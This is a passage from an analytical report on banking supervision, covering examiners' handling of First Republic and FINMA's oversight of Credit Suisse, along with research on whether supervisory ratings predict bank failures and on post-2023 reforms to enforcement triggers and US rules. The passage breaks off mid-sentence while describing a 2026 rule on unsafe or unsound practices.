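First Republic lent to wealthy people, mostly through large mortgages, many of them interest-only at first. Its loan losses since 1985 were tiny. Its assets doubled between 2018 and 2022, to $212.6 billion, and it failed on May 1, 2023. The FDIC later recorded a loss of $15.6 billion.

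First Republic's examiners completed every planned examination and generally sent their letters on time, according to the FDIC's September 2023 review of its supervision of the bank. They rated management 1 in every annual report from 2018 to 2021, and the composite rating was always 2. In five years they made 16 recommendations on safety and soundness, none in the more serious grade. In May 2022, two months after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, they upgraded the bank's liquidity rating from 2 to 1.

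The examiners relied on First Republic's explanation of how it would cope with rising rates. In a typical year, floating rates on about 30 percent of its loans moved to current levels, and the bank made new loans equal to about another 20 percent, so roughly half its loans would earn current rates within a year. Each annual report described this growth and repricing as central to controlling interest-rate risk.

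But First Republic needed cheap new deposits to fund new loans. When rates rose, customers moved money out of checking accounts that paid no interest. The bank's average cost of deposits rose from 0.09 percent in June 2022 to 1.63 percent in January 2023. Borrowers had also been choosing longer fixed-rate periods, and by December 2021 three-quarters of new home loans had a rate fixed for ten years or more. In a planning document for 2022, the FDIC warned that a lasting slowdown in growth could leave assets and liabilities mismatched, but examiners still treated growth mainly as a protection.

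Examiners also viewed the bank's deposits favorably. Examination reports listed uninsured deposits as a concentration, and planning documents described them as potentially unstable. But the largest customers had been with the bank for eight years on average and used many of its services, so examiners expected them to stay. In 2021, examiners noticed that changes to the bank's model had reclassified about $19 billion of recent deposits as long-term, which cut projected withdrawals by nearly $17 billion. They issued a recommendation about the changes, then raised the bank's liquidity rating before it was resolved.

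The bank's own estimates of its economic value of equity gave a clearer warning:

| End of | Economic value of equity | Further change if rates rose 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | $16.7 billion | −12% |
| June 2022 | $13.6 billion | −33% |
| September 2022 | $8.1 billion | −82% |
| December 2022 | $6.9 billion | −117% |

The bank's limit for the measure in the last column was a 25 percent fall. By December, a further two-percentage-point rise in interest rates would have made its equity negative on that measure.

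Examiners learned of the first breach in August 2022. They examined market and funding risk in September but did not mention the breach in their October letter. In November they read in board minutes that the directors had decided to take no action. The examiners planned to lower the rating for sensitivity to market risk in the next annual report, due in May 2023, the month the bank closed.

### Failing to see, then waiting for the annual report

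Supervision of First Republic failed mainly because examiners did not see the danger. They had most of the facts but mistook several of them for strengths. The FDIC's private ratings support this reading, because they were as favorable to First Republic as its official ones. The agency raised the bank's private rating from C to B in early 2021 and left it there until the third quarter of 2022. By contrast, it kept Signature's private rating at C while giving that bank a satisfactory official rating.

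A comparison with other banks might have changed the examiners' view of First Republic's interest-rate risk. In the second quarter of 2021, the bank's model projected that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of its equity by 20 percent. At the median large bank in the FDIC's program, the same rise would have increased the value of equity by 3 percent. The examiners saw no breach because First Republic was still within its own limit, and they had not been given the median, which staff at headquarters calculated for the reviewers after the bank failed.

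From August 2022 the examiners had clear evidence of danger but escalated too slowly. The reviewers thought the examiners could have downgraded the bank or told it to reduce the risk at once. This failure probably did less harm than the earlier one, because by then the bank could sell mortgages only at a loss, and FDIC officials doubted that it could still buy protection against higher rates on reasonable terms. It could still raise capital, and raised $397 million in February 2023, but the fair value of its loans was $22 billion below their book value.

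As at Silicon Valley Bank, the best time to act was 2021, before rates rose. Examiners would have had some support from inside First Republic, whose own risk committee had been warned in a 2020 presentation that the bank would need "a carefully planned exit strategy" if rates began to rise. The reviewers expected that managers would still have resisted, and they could not say whether earlier action would have saved the bank. They also found that examiners had accepted managers' strategies and assumptions because of the managers' strong record, so deference contributed to the examiners' failure to see the risks.

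Once the run on First Republic had begun, downgrades themselves became dangerous. The bank lost $96 billion of deposits between March 10 and 24, and survived by borrowing and because 11 large banks deposited $30 billion to support it. The FDIC cut its composite rating to 3 on March 31 and to 5 on April 28. The second downgrade put it in a more restricted class of borrowers at the Federal Reserve, which effectively ended its ability to borrow there, and it closed three days later. An official's fear that a downgrade will make a bank fail is much more reasonable during a run than a year earlier.

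Capital rules did not help at First Republic either. FDIC OIG (2023) found that the bank was well capitalized throughout each examination cycle.

### Credit Suisse: a supervisor that kept pressing

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, gave Credit Suisse its highest risk rating in 2020. The bank went through repeated scandals from 2018, and in 2021 it was hit by the collapse of Greensill, a finance company whose loans it had packaged for its clients, and of Archegos, an investment firm that left it with heavy losses. Customers withdrew money rapidly from late 2022, and on March 19, 2023, the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take over the bank with state support.

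FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) lists what the agency had done:

| FINMA's action | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| On-site reviews | 2018–2022 | 108 |
| Corrections required | 2018–2022 | 382, of which 113 high-risk or critical |
| Preliminary investigations | Since 2012 | 43 |
| Reprimands | Since 2012 | 9 |
| Criminal charges filed | Since 2012 | 16 |
| Completed proceedings against the bank | Since 2012 | 11 |
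| Completed proceedings against individuals | Since 2012 | 3 |

These totals show effort, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also made many findings. The better evidence is that FINMA went beyond findings. It made the bank hold extra capital, restricted some of its business, and ordered a written record of the responsibilities of roughly 600 senior managers. After Greensill and Archegos, it wrote to the chairman doubting that the existing management could run the bank in difficult times. By the last quarter of 2022, 11 of the 13 members of the executive board were new. The turnover also hurt the bank, which lost experienced people and changed both its chairman and its chief executive twice in three years.

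FINMA also pressed Credit Suisse to reduce bonuses. Over ten years, the bank lost a total of 2.1 billion Swiss francs and awarded more than 33 billion in variable pay. In response to FINMA's pressure, it cut the planned amount from 2.5 billion to 2 billion francs for 2021 and from 1.75 billion to 1 billion for 2022.

### The powers FINMA said it lacked

FINMA argued that Swiss law had stopped it from doing more:

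- It could not fine a bank.
- It could make its enforcement cases public only in exceptional circumstances.
- It could intervene in a bank's strategy only by showing that the strategy created risks that the bank's capital did not cover.
- Its guidance told banks to cut bonuses after bad years, but a bank could depart from this if it explained why.
- To punish a manager, it had to prove that the person's own conduct had culpably caused a serious breach.

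The last limit mattered a great deal at Credit Suisse, where numerous committees made it hard to tell who had made a decision. FINMA therefore wanted a "senior managers regime", which would assign each major responsibility to a named person in advance. It also noted that banks hired the audit firms that did much of FINMA's checking.

The case for fines is weaker than the case for naming the people responsible. When FINMA objected to Credit Suisse's bonuses in 2017, the bank answered that restructuring costs and fines from older cases had lowered its results. Shareholders had borne those fines, and managers used them to justify protecting their own pay. A fine from FINMA might have ended the same way unless individuals had to pay part of it.

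FINMA had an obvious interest in blaming the law. Thomas Hirschi, the head of its banking division, said the regulator had intervened "early and resolutely" and that the bank's managers had responded with demands for regulatory relief (The Swiss Times, *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management*, 2023). The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) largely supported this account of the bank. It held Credit Suisse's directors and executives responsible, noted that they "had defied numerous interventions by FINMA", and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis.

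But the committee also found a serious mistake that FINMA's lack of powers did not explain. In 2017 the agency granted Credit Suisse relief from capital requirements. *Swiss Bank Watchdog Blundered on Credit Suisse, Report Finds* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports the committee's conclusion that this relief hid the bank's true state and prevented timely correction. Without it, the bank would have fallen below its minimum capital in 2022, according to *Swiss report fingers Finma on Credit Suisse capital ratio* (Risk.net).

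FINMA replies that a rule introduced in 2013 obliged it to grant relief to the group's main banking company. That may excuse part of the decision. The relief had large consequences, though, because Swiss law lets FINMA force a bank to restructure if it misses its capital requirements and does not correct this by a deadline. A breach in 2022 could have let FINMA use this power, its strongest, months before the final run, but relaxing the requirement had made the power harder to use. FINMA also judged the bank too favorably elsewhere. A FINMA report on the period before the rescue gave the bank full marks for its resolution planning, the preparations for an orderly failure, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

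In December 2024, 21 months after the Credit Suisse rescue, FINMA (2024) was still asking for the power to impose fines and intervene earlier, more freedom to publicize its work, and a responsibility regime for managers. It said it had lacked these tools, unlike supervisors in other countries.

### Lack of will and lack of power

US supervisors already had several of the powers that FINMA wanted, including fines and public orders. The FDIC used none of them to address Signature's liquidity weakness, although it had been recording the problem since 2019. New powers would have made little difference at Signature, because the FDIC had not yet given the bank the lower rating that would have supported using those it had.

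For most of the period, examiners did not see First Republic's weakness as a danger. More power or determination would have helped little before the summer of 2022, because examiners who believe a bank is strong have no reason to use either. They needed someone to show them how different First Republic had become from other banks. From that summer, they knew enough to act, but they waited until the annual report to downgrade the bank.

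Credit Suisse comes closest to a case in which the supervisor used all its powers. FINMA tried most of what the law allowed to change managers' conduct and pay, but the bank did not change enough. However, FINMA had helped to set the limit on its own powers over capital.

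## What the failures share, and whether it holds for banks in general

Examiners recorded a serious weakness at Washington Mutual, IndyMac, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank between 16 months and seven years before each one failed. Supervisors did not complete a formal enforcement action over that weakness at any of the four. Two of the banks also faced anti-money-laundering measures, which the table leaves out.

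| | Washington Mutual | IndyMac | Silicon Valley Bank | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First serious finding | 2003, on underwriting | 2001, on inflated appraisals | Nov. 2, 2021, on liquidity | 2019, on emergency funding |
| First composite downgrade | Feb. 27, 2008 | Aug. 2001, reversed in 2002; again on Jan. 17, 2008 | Aug. 17, 2022 | March 11, 2023 |
| First informal action | March 17, 2008 | June 20, 2008 | None; draft unfinished | None |
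| First formal action | None | None; order never executed | None | None |
| Failure | Sept. 25, 2008 | July 11, 2008 | March 10, 2023 | March 12, 2023 |
| Months from finding to downgrade | At least 50 | Up to 4, then about 80 to the second | 9.5 | At least 38 |
| Months from downgrade to informal action | Under 1 | 5, from the second | – | – |
| Months from downgrade to failure | 7 | 6, from the second | 7 | One day |

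The starting date for each bank is a matter of judgment. IndyMac's is the most doubtful because examiners left the details of the appraisals out of their report. The later dates are firmer. Three of the banks closed six or seven months after their composite rating fell to 3. If supervisors had taken ten months to move from a downgrade to an informal action, as the Federal Reserve did in the case GAO cites, all four banks would have closed before the action was taken.

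The OTS cut the two thrifts' ratings only after the mortgage market had deteriorated, and the losses that persuaded it to do so were also alarming depositors and lenders. The short gap between downgrade and failure therefore doesn't mean that downgrades cause banks to fail.

### The steps they have in common

Four steps recur between the finding and the failure, but only Washington Mutual went through all of them.

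Profits reassured supervisors at Washington Mutual, and rising house prices did much the same at IndyMac. Profits seem to have mattered less at the two banks that failed in 2023, where plentiful securities or cash reassured examiners instead.

Supervisors of Washington Mutual and Silicon Valley Bank treated plans to fix problems as progress. Washington Mutual's managers presented new plans year after year. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors decided not to cite the lack of a chief risk officer because the bank was looking for one. Signature doesn't fit this pattern, since FDIC staff thought its managers were dismissive and rated them satisfactory anyway. IndyMac mostly doesn't fit either, because the OTS often didn't ask it to correct anything.

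Examiners repeated their findings at Washington Mutual and Signature. At IndyMac they found appraisal problems in 2001 and again in 2007, with little in between. Repeated findings were largely absent at Silicon Valley Bank. Its liquidity findings had been open for 16 months when it failed, and many of the OCC's findings take longer than that to close.

Silicon Valley Bank is the clearest case of supervisors postponing a downgrade until they had more evidence. In the autumn of 2021, officials held back a poor governance rating for its parent company. Washington Mutual's supervisors also waited, wanting to see losses first. IndyMac doesn't fit this pattern, because the OTS delayed enforcement there in 2008 rather than the downgrade. Signature's cash holdings probably did more to delay a downgrade than any search for evidence.

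First Republic is a reason not to generalize too far from this list. It was larger than Signature, and its examiners had no serious earlier findings to repeat.

### Most warnings precede no failure

All these banks are in the record because they failed, which makes the warnings about them look more predictive than they were. Suppose supervisors flag 10 of 100 banks, and the only one that later fails is among those 10. An investigator who starts from the failure finds a clear warning and asks why nobody acted on it. But an examiner reviewing the flagged banks beforehand would have had ten warnings, nine of them about banks that would survive.

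Most banks with poor supervisory ratings do not fail within a year. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) examines confidential ratings of about 10,000 US commercial banks from 2000 to 2023, some 550 of which failed. In an average year, about 29 in every 10,000 banks failed, while about 1,000 in every 10,000 had a composite rating of 3 or worse. Even if that group included 27 of the 29 failures, which is roughly what the ratings imply, about 97 percent of its banks would have survived the year.

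Stronger measures also fall mostly on banks that survive. Federal agencies had taken public enforcement action against more than 80 percent of the banks that failed, but also against about 35 percent of those that didn't. Because far more banks survived than failed, only about 12 percent of the banks that faced such action later failed.

The 80 percent figure also overstates how well supervisors did, because it counts orders issued at any time before the bank failed, and GAO found that orders often came late.

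GAO's figures for the OCC show that old, unresolved findings are also common. Almost none are followed by the bank's collapse.

But survival doesn't prove a warning was false. Some of the nine surviving banks may have raised capital or stopped a dangerous line of lending because supervisors pressed them to. Others would have been fine if left alone, and a count of warnings and failures doesn't show which banks are which.

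### Whether supervisors see failure coming

Supervisors usually know that a bank is in deep trouble in the year before it fails, but they know much less five years before. The figures below are the shares of composite ratings in the data that Correia and colleagues used.

| | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All banks | 89% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Banks within five years of failure | 52% | 12% | 13% | 24% |
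| Banks within one year of failure | 7% | 6% | 17% | 70% |

By this measure, the most notorious cases are exceptions. Silicon Valley Bank's last composite rating was a 3, and Signature had a 2 until the day before it closed. Only 13 percent of ratings in the final year before a failure were 3 or better.

Only about 30 percent of banks rated 5 failed within three years, although the official scale calls failure at that level highly probable. About 6 percent of banks rated 4 failed in the same period.

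Correia and colleagues also compared how well ratings and public accounts predict failure. Their test amounts to taking one bank that will fail and one that won't, then checking whether a measure ranks the first as riskier. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. For failures within a year, ratings were right 96 percent of the time and a few figures from the accounts 94 percent. For failures four to five years away, ratings were right 66 percent of the time and the accounts 78 percent. In conference slides on the same work, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) called the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive".

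Rimmy Tomy, an accounting scholar at the University of Chicago, doubts that even the one-year result shows much foresight. Tomy (2026) argued that supervisors may give a bank a 5 only once its failure is obvious from outside, partly to protect their own reputations. Predicting failure a year ahead is also relatively easy, since a decades-old formula based on accounting ratios can predict corporate bankruptcy that early with about 95 percent accuracy. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) themselves found in *Failing Banks* that bank failures since 1863 were highly predictable from simple, publicly available accounts.

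Another reason for doubt is that supervisors usually decide when a bank closes. All but 28 of the 557 bank failures since 2000 fell on a Friday, the FDIC's preferred day. A supervisor that gives a bank a rating of 5 in January and closes it in June is partly predicting its own decision. Depositors had much more influence over when the large banks closed. Washington Mutual closed on a Thursday, Signature on a Sunday and First Republic on a Monday.

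Ratings were least accurate for fast-growing banks. The banks whose loans had grown fastest over three years were the most likely to fail over the next five, but their ratings were only slightly worse than other banks'. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may overlook the danger in a boom, as investors do, or may fear the economic and political consequences of holding back a bank that turns out to be sound.

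IndyMac, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, three of the four banks in the first table, fit this pattern closely. All three grew very fast and had satisfactory composite ratings for most or all of that time. Growth may therefore be a better early sign of failure than a large number of open findings. But the selection problem applies to growth too. Being in the fastest-growing fifth of banks added only about 1.2 percentage points to a bank's longer-run chance of failing.

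### When the supervisors quit

To learn whether supervision changes how banks behave, researchers need to compare banks that received different amounts of it for reasons unrelated to their health. Bad flight connections once led to such a difference.

In September 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised thrifts in Texas and four neighboring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 quit rather than move. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts. Examiners, who were a separate workforce at the time, also made 28 percent fewer examinations per thrift. Supervision stayed thin until early 1986, when other districts lent about 250 people for an intensive six-week effort.

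Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same rules. They found these changes relative to the other thrifts:

- Risky real estate investments rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets on average, and by more than 7 points by the end of 1985.
- Assets grew 15 to 21 percent more.
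- Reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because of items such as goodwill. Without those items, capital fell by about one percentage point.

Kandrac and Schlusche tested in several ways whether oil and property in 1980s Texas could explain the extra risk. They found that thrifts in Arkansas took more risk than thrifts across the border in Missouri, though neither state had much oil. They found no such change at similar commercial banks in the same district, which had other supervisors. The timing also points to supervision, because the extra risk stopped growing when the borrowed staff arrived.

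They estimated that the loss of supervisors caused about 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion. This estimate is rougher than the others because they assumed that risky lending made failure as likely in this district as elsewhere. The district's failed thrifts were also about three times as likely as other failed thrifts to have been short of capital a year before they closed. In the published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche attributed the higher cost of the district's failures partly to such delays in closure.

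This is strong evidence that supervision restrains banks, but it comes from comparing ordinary supervision with almost none, so it can't show what five more examiners would have achieved at Silicon Valley Bank.

A study of large banks comes closer to that question. The Federal Reserve's district offices pay most attention to the biggest firms in their own district, so a bank that ranks near the top in one district might get less attention in another with more large banks. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported that the top five firms in a district received 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than similarly sized firms outside the top five. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that the banks with more attention held less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or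 earning less. This comparison isolates the effect of supervision less well than the Dallas one, because being among the biggest banks in a district may bring other advantages.

### Strict and lenient examiners

Attention is one thing and severity another. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed timetable, so the same bank gets judged by two agencies in turn. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare them. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The study covered 15 years of examinations at banks with less than $10 billion in assets, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

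Correia and colleagues used the rotation as a natural experiment to study the 2008 crisis. If a state agency had led a bank's last examination before Lehman Brothers collapsed, a federal agency was usually due to lead the next one. Whether a bank faced the stricter federal examiner early in the crisis therefore depended largely on its place in the rotation. Banks due for a federal examination had looked similar to those due for a state one at the end of 2007. The early result also tended to last, because overstretched supervisors kept concentrating on the banks they had already marked as troubled.

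| Outcome, late 2008 to 2013 | Average | Effect of an early federal examination |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rating of 3 or worse | 21% | +9.5 points |
| Chance of public enforcement action | 18% | +5.7 points |
| Chance of failure | 3.4% | +3.2 points |
| Days from Lehman's collapse to failure | 962 | −432 |
| Cost to the FDIC, as a share of a failed bank's assets | 22% | −9 points |
| Growth in loans | 14% | −5.8 points |

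The estimates for ratings, enforcement and failure are based on about 3,600 banks and are fairly precise. The estimates for speed and cost are based on only 116 failures, and the cost estimate is barely distinguishable from zero.

Strict examiners achieved much of this by making banks admit their losses. Banks that had a strict examiner early on were more likely to correct accounts they had already filed, and they paid smaller dividends. Among failing banks generally, equity fell by about 9 percentage points of assets over their last five years, and about 4 of those points came through such corrections. This matters for prompt corrective action because reported capital falls late, and a determined examiner can make it fall sooner. Correia and colleagues have since made it central to their argument that closures follow hard information about a bank's equity and that supervisors help produce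 that information.

The two experiments differ in timing, which explains why thrifts failed more often when supervision vanished but banks failed more often when it got stricter. In 1983 the thrifts had not yet made many of their worst loans, so supervisors could still have prevented those loans. By late 2008 banks already held the bad loans, and a strict examiner could only force them to recognize the losses, conserve cash or close.

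### What strictness costs

The lower cost per failure doesn't show that strictness saved the insurance fund money overall. In an invented example that roughly matches the estimated effects, lenient examiners and strict examiners each oversee 100 banks, and each bank has $100 of assets. Two banks fail under the lenient examiners and cost the fund $27 each, while five fail under the strict examiners and cost $18 each. The fund pays $54 for the lenient group and $90 for the strict one.

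Part of the apparent saving may come from closing healthier banks, which are cheaper to close. Correia and colleagues calculated that faster closure explains at most about a third of the saving. Some banks that lenient examiners left open evidently survived through 2013, as defenders of forbearance predict. Others may have survived in weak condition and lent badly, at a cost that doesn't appear in the fund's accounts.

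An early strict examination also reduced lending. Loans at the average bank grew 14 percent from mid-2008 to the end of 2013, and the examination cut that growth by nearly 6 percentage points. It also left banks with about 3 percent fewer branches. Some of the lost lending was probably not worth making, because lenient examiners may let a bank keep refinancing borrowers who will never repay. But business loans fell too, even though fewer of them were going bad, so some sound borrowers probably went without credit. The difference in lending had disappeared by the end of 2018.

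Tomy points out that this research can't establish how strict supervisors should be. It shows that stricter examiners get different results from lenient ones, and that a town's supply of credit may depend on which examiner its bank happened to get. Correia and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether US supervision is too harsh or too soft.

Another limitation of nearly all these studies is that at least one author worked for the Federal Reserve and much of the evidence is confidential, so outsiders can't easily check it. But the findings don't especially favor supervisors, which makes them more credible.

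The rotation experiment also excluded banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and most of the failures in it came from bad loans. It is therefore a fair guide to what a stricter OTS might have done with a small mortgage lender in 2008, but not to a run on a bank full of government-backed securities. For large banks, the best evidence is the study of supervisory hours, in which extra attention reduced risk without slowing growth. If that result and the one on crisis lending both hold, strict supervision does the least harm in good years, when the supervisors of Washington Mutual and Silicon Valley Bank found it hardest to justify.

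## Rules meant to make supervisors act sooner

Supervisors find it hardest to restrict a bank while it is making money. If a rule required action at a fixed point, they would not have to argue over whether the danger is real. GAO has pressed for such rules since the bank failures of 2023, and the FDIC adopted a mild one that August. In 2025 the agencies changed direction under new leaders, who want examiners to raise fewer issues and concentrate on risks that could cause a bank to fail.

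### Triggers other than capital

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature both failed with strong capital, so prompt corrective action never applied. In its March 2024 report, GAO asked Congress to consider adding earlier triggers based on factors such as interest-rate risk, concentrated assets or poor management. A bank that set one off would face mandatory measures before losing any capital. After First Republic failed, the FDIC's inspector general recommended that the FDIC explore the idea with other regulators, and the agency agreed, according to Banking Exchange's *FDIC “Missed Opportunities” in First Republic Bank Supervision*.

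Congress had already passed two laws meant to make supervisors act sooner. One of them, section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, provides for standards in areas such as management, interest-rate risk and growth. If a bank falls short of the standards, its supervisor may demand a plan. If the bank then fails to produce an acceptable plan or carry it out, the supervisor must issue an order. Supervisors therefore have to act only if they first choose to demand a plan, which they seldom do. FDIC officials told GAO they had used section 39 to escalate only three times since January 2018. Federal Reserve officials had not used it, and noted that it doesn't cover holding companies. GAO said in November 2024 that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable section 39 standards for governance and risk management, which may have delayed stronger action at Silicon Valley Bank.

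The Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to create a system of early intervention for large bank holding companies, using forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it.

GAO did not propose specific numbers. The triggers below are invented to show when simple rules of this kind would have applied to the banks that failed in 2023.

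| Invented trigger | When it would have applied | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Serious finding still open after one examination cycle | Signature: by 2020. Silicon Valley Bank: about November 2022 | Examiners give the finding a lower grade, or close it too soon |
| Assets double in two years | Silicon Valley Bank and Signature: by the end of 2021 | It misses First Republic, which took four years to double |
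| Bank breaches its own interest-rate limit | Silicon Valley Bank: 2017. First Republic: June 2022 | The bank loosens the limit or changes its model |

The trigger based on asset growth looks the most promising. Between 2019 and 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 percent and Signature's by 134 percent, while median growth among 19 similar banks was 33 percent. But fast growth raises a bank's chance of failing only slightly, so most of the banks the trigger flagged would be sound.

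A rule based on the age of findings could trigger enforcement unnecessarily even more often. If enforcement had been required once a finding was two years old, the rule would eventually have applied to about 1,900 of the OCC findings that GAO studied, more than a quarter of the total. Almost none of the banks with those findings collapsed.

Banks can also adjust what a trigger measures, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its deposit model and Signature did with its warning level for crypto deposits. If breaching an internal limit automatically led to restrictions, banks would set looser limits, and supervisors would lose a useful early sign of trouble.

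FDIC officials told GAO that triggers would help banks avoid the mistakes behind the recent failures and would cost little. But they worried that the causes of past crises might not matter in the next one. A trigger written after 2008 would probably have targeted risky mortgages, which did not cause Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The officials also thought the public might see some triggers as restrictions on lending.

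These are good reasons to choose triggers carefully, but supervisors using their judgment have also made expensive mistakes. A senator or a persuasive chief executive can't talk a supervisor out of an automatic measure. But a supervisor who doesn't want to apply the measure may still be able to help the bank avoid triggering it, as IndyMac's backdated capital shows.

### A clock on open findings

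The FDIC's rule of August 29, 2023 requires examiners to consider enforcement when a matter requiring board attention, at the time the agency's more serious grade of finding, is repeated or still uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. An examiner who decides against enforcement must justify that in writing to regional managers, who can disagree. FDIC officials told GAO they planned to go further and expect examiners to escalate in these cases.

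Examiners always had to make a case for acting, and now they must also make one for waiting. This leaves a record of why they waited, which investigators of earlier failures often lacked.

GAO found that the rule would have made examiners consider enforcement at Signature as early as 2019, because liquidity recommendations from 2018 were still open. It is unclear whether they would have taken enforcement action. The rule sets no deadline for the written justification, and the FDIC's New York office was already taking most of a year to send some letters. The time limit for considering enforcement also starts only if examiners give a finding the more serious grade. Washington Mutual once persuaded the OTS to lower the grade of an underwriting finding, and a bank facing a time limit would have more reason to try.

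The Federal Reserve set no such deadline for supervisors to act. Its guidance listed ten factors for examiners to weigh, including the number of open findings and how material they were, but it set no threshold for the number and did not define "material." GAO thought this vagueness could have contributed to the delays at Silicon Valley Bank and recommended measurable criteria. Federal Reserve officials answered that examiners need discretion to fit their response to each bank and to deal with new risks. A Bank for International Settlements report that GAO cites favors combining the two, with rules setting a minimum and supervisors using judgment beyond it.

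The examiners GAO interviewed about Silicon Valley Bank generally called the procedures clear and easy to apply, though a few wanted more detail. Their answers weaken GAO's diagnosis. If they understood the procedures and still waited, clearer wording would have made little difference, and a deadline to act or explain the delay might have helped more.

The number of findings would also be a poor trigger for supervisory action. GAO counted 68 findings that the Federal Reserve issued to Silicon Valley Bank from 2018 until the bank failed, and only 15 of them concerned liquidity or risk management.

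GAO also found that the OCC generally follows its own escalation procedures, which include recording disagreements between examiners and their supervisors. It urged the FDIC to rotate the case managers responsible for large banks so that they don't grow too close to the bank managers they oversee, and later repeated the advice, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. But rotation can also delay action, as at Silicon Valley Bank, where officials' reluctance to contradict the previous team helped delay a poor governance rating.

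### Barr's plans for faster supervision

In the letter introducing his April 2023 review, Michael Barr promised to improve the "speed, force, and agility" of the Federal Reserve's supervision. He wanted supervisors to be able to make a badly run bank hold more capital or liquidity until it fixed its controls, and he suggested limits on dividends or executives' bonuses in some cases. JD Supra reported that the Federal Reserve also planned to re-evaluate its stress tests.

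Extra capital or liquidity would have protected depositors while a bank was still fixing its problems, which ordinary findings don't do. Barr wanted examiners to move faster, but his plan still left them to decide when a bank's condition was bad enough to act. In February 2024 the Federal Reserve accepted GAO's recommendation to set measurable criteria for when to act, but GAO reported that November, twenty months after the failures, that the Fed had not carried it out.

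### Bowman's change of direction

Bowman, Barr's successor, thought examiners' job should be narrower. In operating principles dated October 29, 2025 and published on November 18, she told staff to put risks that could materially affect a bank's finances ahead of procedural or documentation failings. She also told them not to assume that existing practices would continue, according to Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025).

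In a January 2026 speech that the BIS published, Bowman said the principles direct staff to "identify and require early remediation" of such risks. In February, she said all examination programs would continue, but staff would give priority to risks that could damage a bank's finances or make it fail (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The principles cover where examiners should look, but don't define "early" or specify what happens if nobody acts. On the day they came out, Barr, who had stayed on as a governor, warned that changes of this kind would "make it harder for examiners to act before it is too late", as Ryser reported in *Fed's Oversight Cuts Present Risks To America-Barr*. He particularly objected to giving management less weight in ratings. According to RegReport's *Fed’s Barr warns of ‘real dangers’ from weakened bank supervision* (2025), he argued that good managers can make up for unexpected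 trouble and bad ones can worsen modest weaknesses.

The Federal Reserve rates large holding companies on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Previously, a company with one deficient rating lost its "well managed" status, which lets it expand and buy other businesses more freely. Under a November 2025 rule, a company can have one Deficient-1 rating and keep the status. The rule also removed the presumption that a Deficient-1 rating leads to enforcement. Bowman supported the change because, she argued, many large banks had been classed as badly managed even though they met expectations for capital and liquidity.

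Barr (2025) dissented in *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr*. He gave the example of a company that could still count as well managed despite material weaknesses in capital planning and serious deficiencies in cybersecurity, internal audit and money-laundering controls. He considered this unlawful because the law requires a company that receives a management rating to have a satisfactory one to count as well managed, and he regarded the governance rating as a management rating. He would have preferred a single composite rating that let supervisors judge the company as a whole.

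Silicon Valley Bank's parent closely fits Barr's concern. Its only deficient rating was a Deficient-1 for governance, so under the new rule it would have kept its "well managed" status and faced no presumption of enforcement. The bank itself would not have kept that status, because its composite rating was 3. The old presumption accomplished little, though, since supervisors never issued the memorandum it called for. The Federal Reserve should have added a deadline to the presumption instead of removing it.

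Bowman also planned to cut the Board's supervision division by about 30 percent. Reserve Banks need the agreement of the division's officials to change a large bank's rating, so the cut might leave them fewer people to consult or make them wait longer for those who remain. At Signature, vacancies on the examination team delayed the FDIC's letters.

**Monthly reports.** In September 2026 Bowman called for monthly reports to the Federal Reserve's leaders on matters where examiners were unsure whether to act. She said the first results of the Starling review supported her call for new reporting practices (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). Because an examiner's own doubt would trigger a report, the proposal suits cases in which staff see a danger but don't know who can decide. It would also make it harder for leaders to say later that nobody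 told them.

It depends on examiners admitting that they are undecided, so it would miss a bank like First Republic, where examiners were confident and wrong. A report also does not oblige its readers to act. Senior officials and the Board of Governors both heard about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses in the months before it failed, but neither warning led to an order.

In October 2026 the Federal Reserve announced that it would organize supervision into five regions, each under one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). This is the most direct answer to the complaint that nobody knew who could decide, provided that the regional leaders can downgrade a large bank without first persuading officials in Washington. The plan would also raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, as tailoring did before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

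### A binding definition of unsafe banking

The OCC and the FDIC have gone further by writing their new standards into regulation. They proposed a rule in October 2025, issued the final version on August 27, 2026, and put it into force on November 2. It sets the first binding definition of "unsafe or unsound practice", the main legal ground for an order against a bank. The Federal Reserve did not join but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). A future Fed vice chair could withdraw that guidance more easily than the OCC and the FDIC could repeal their rule.

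The OCC (2026) published the text and the agencies' reasons. The rule creates three levels:

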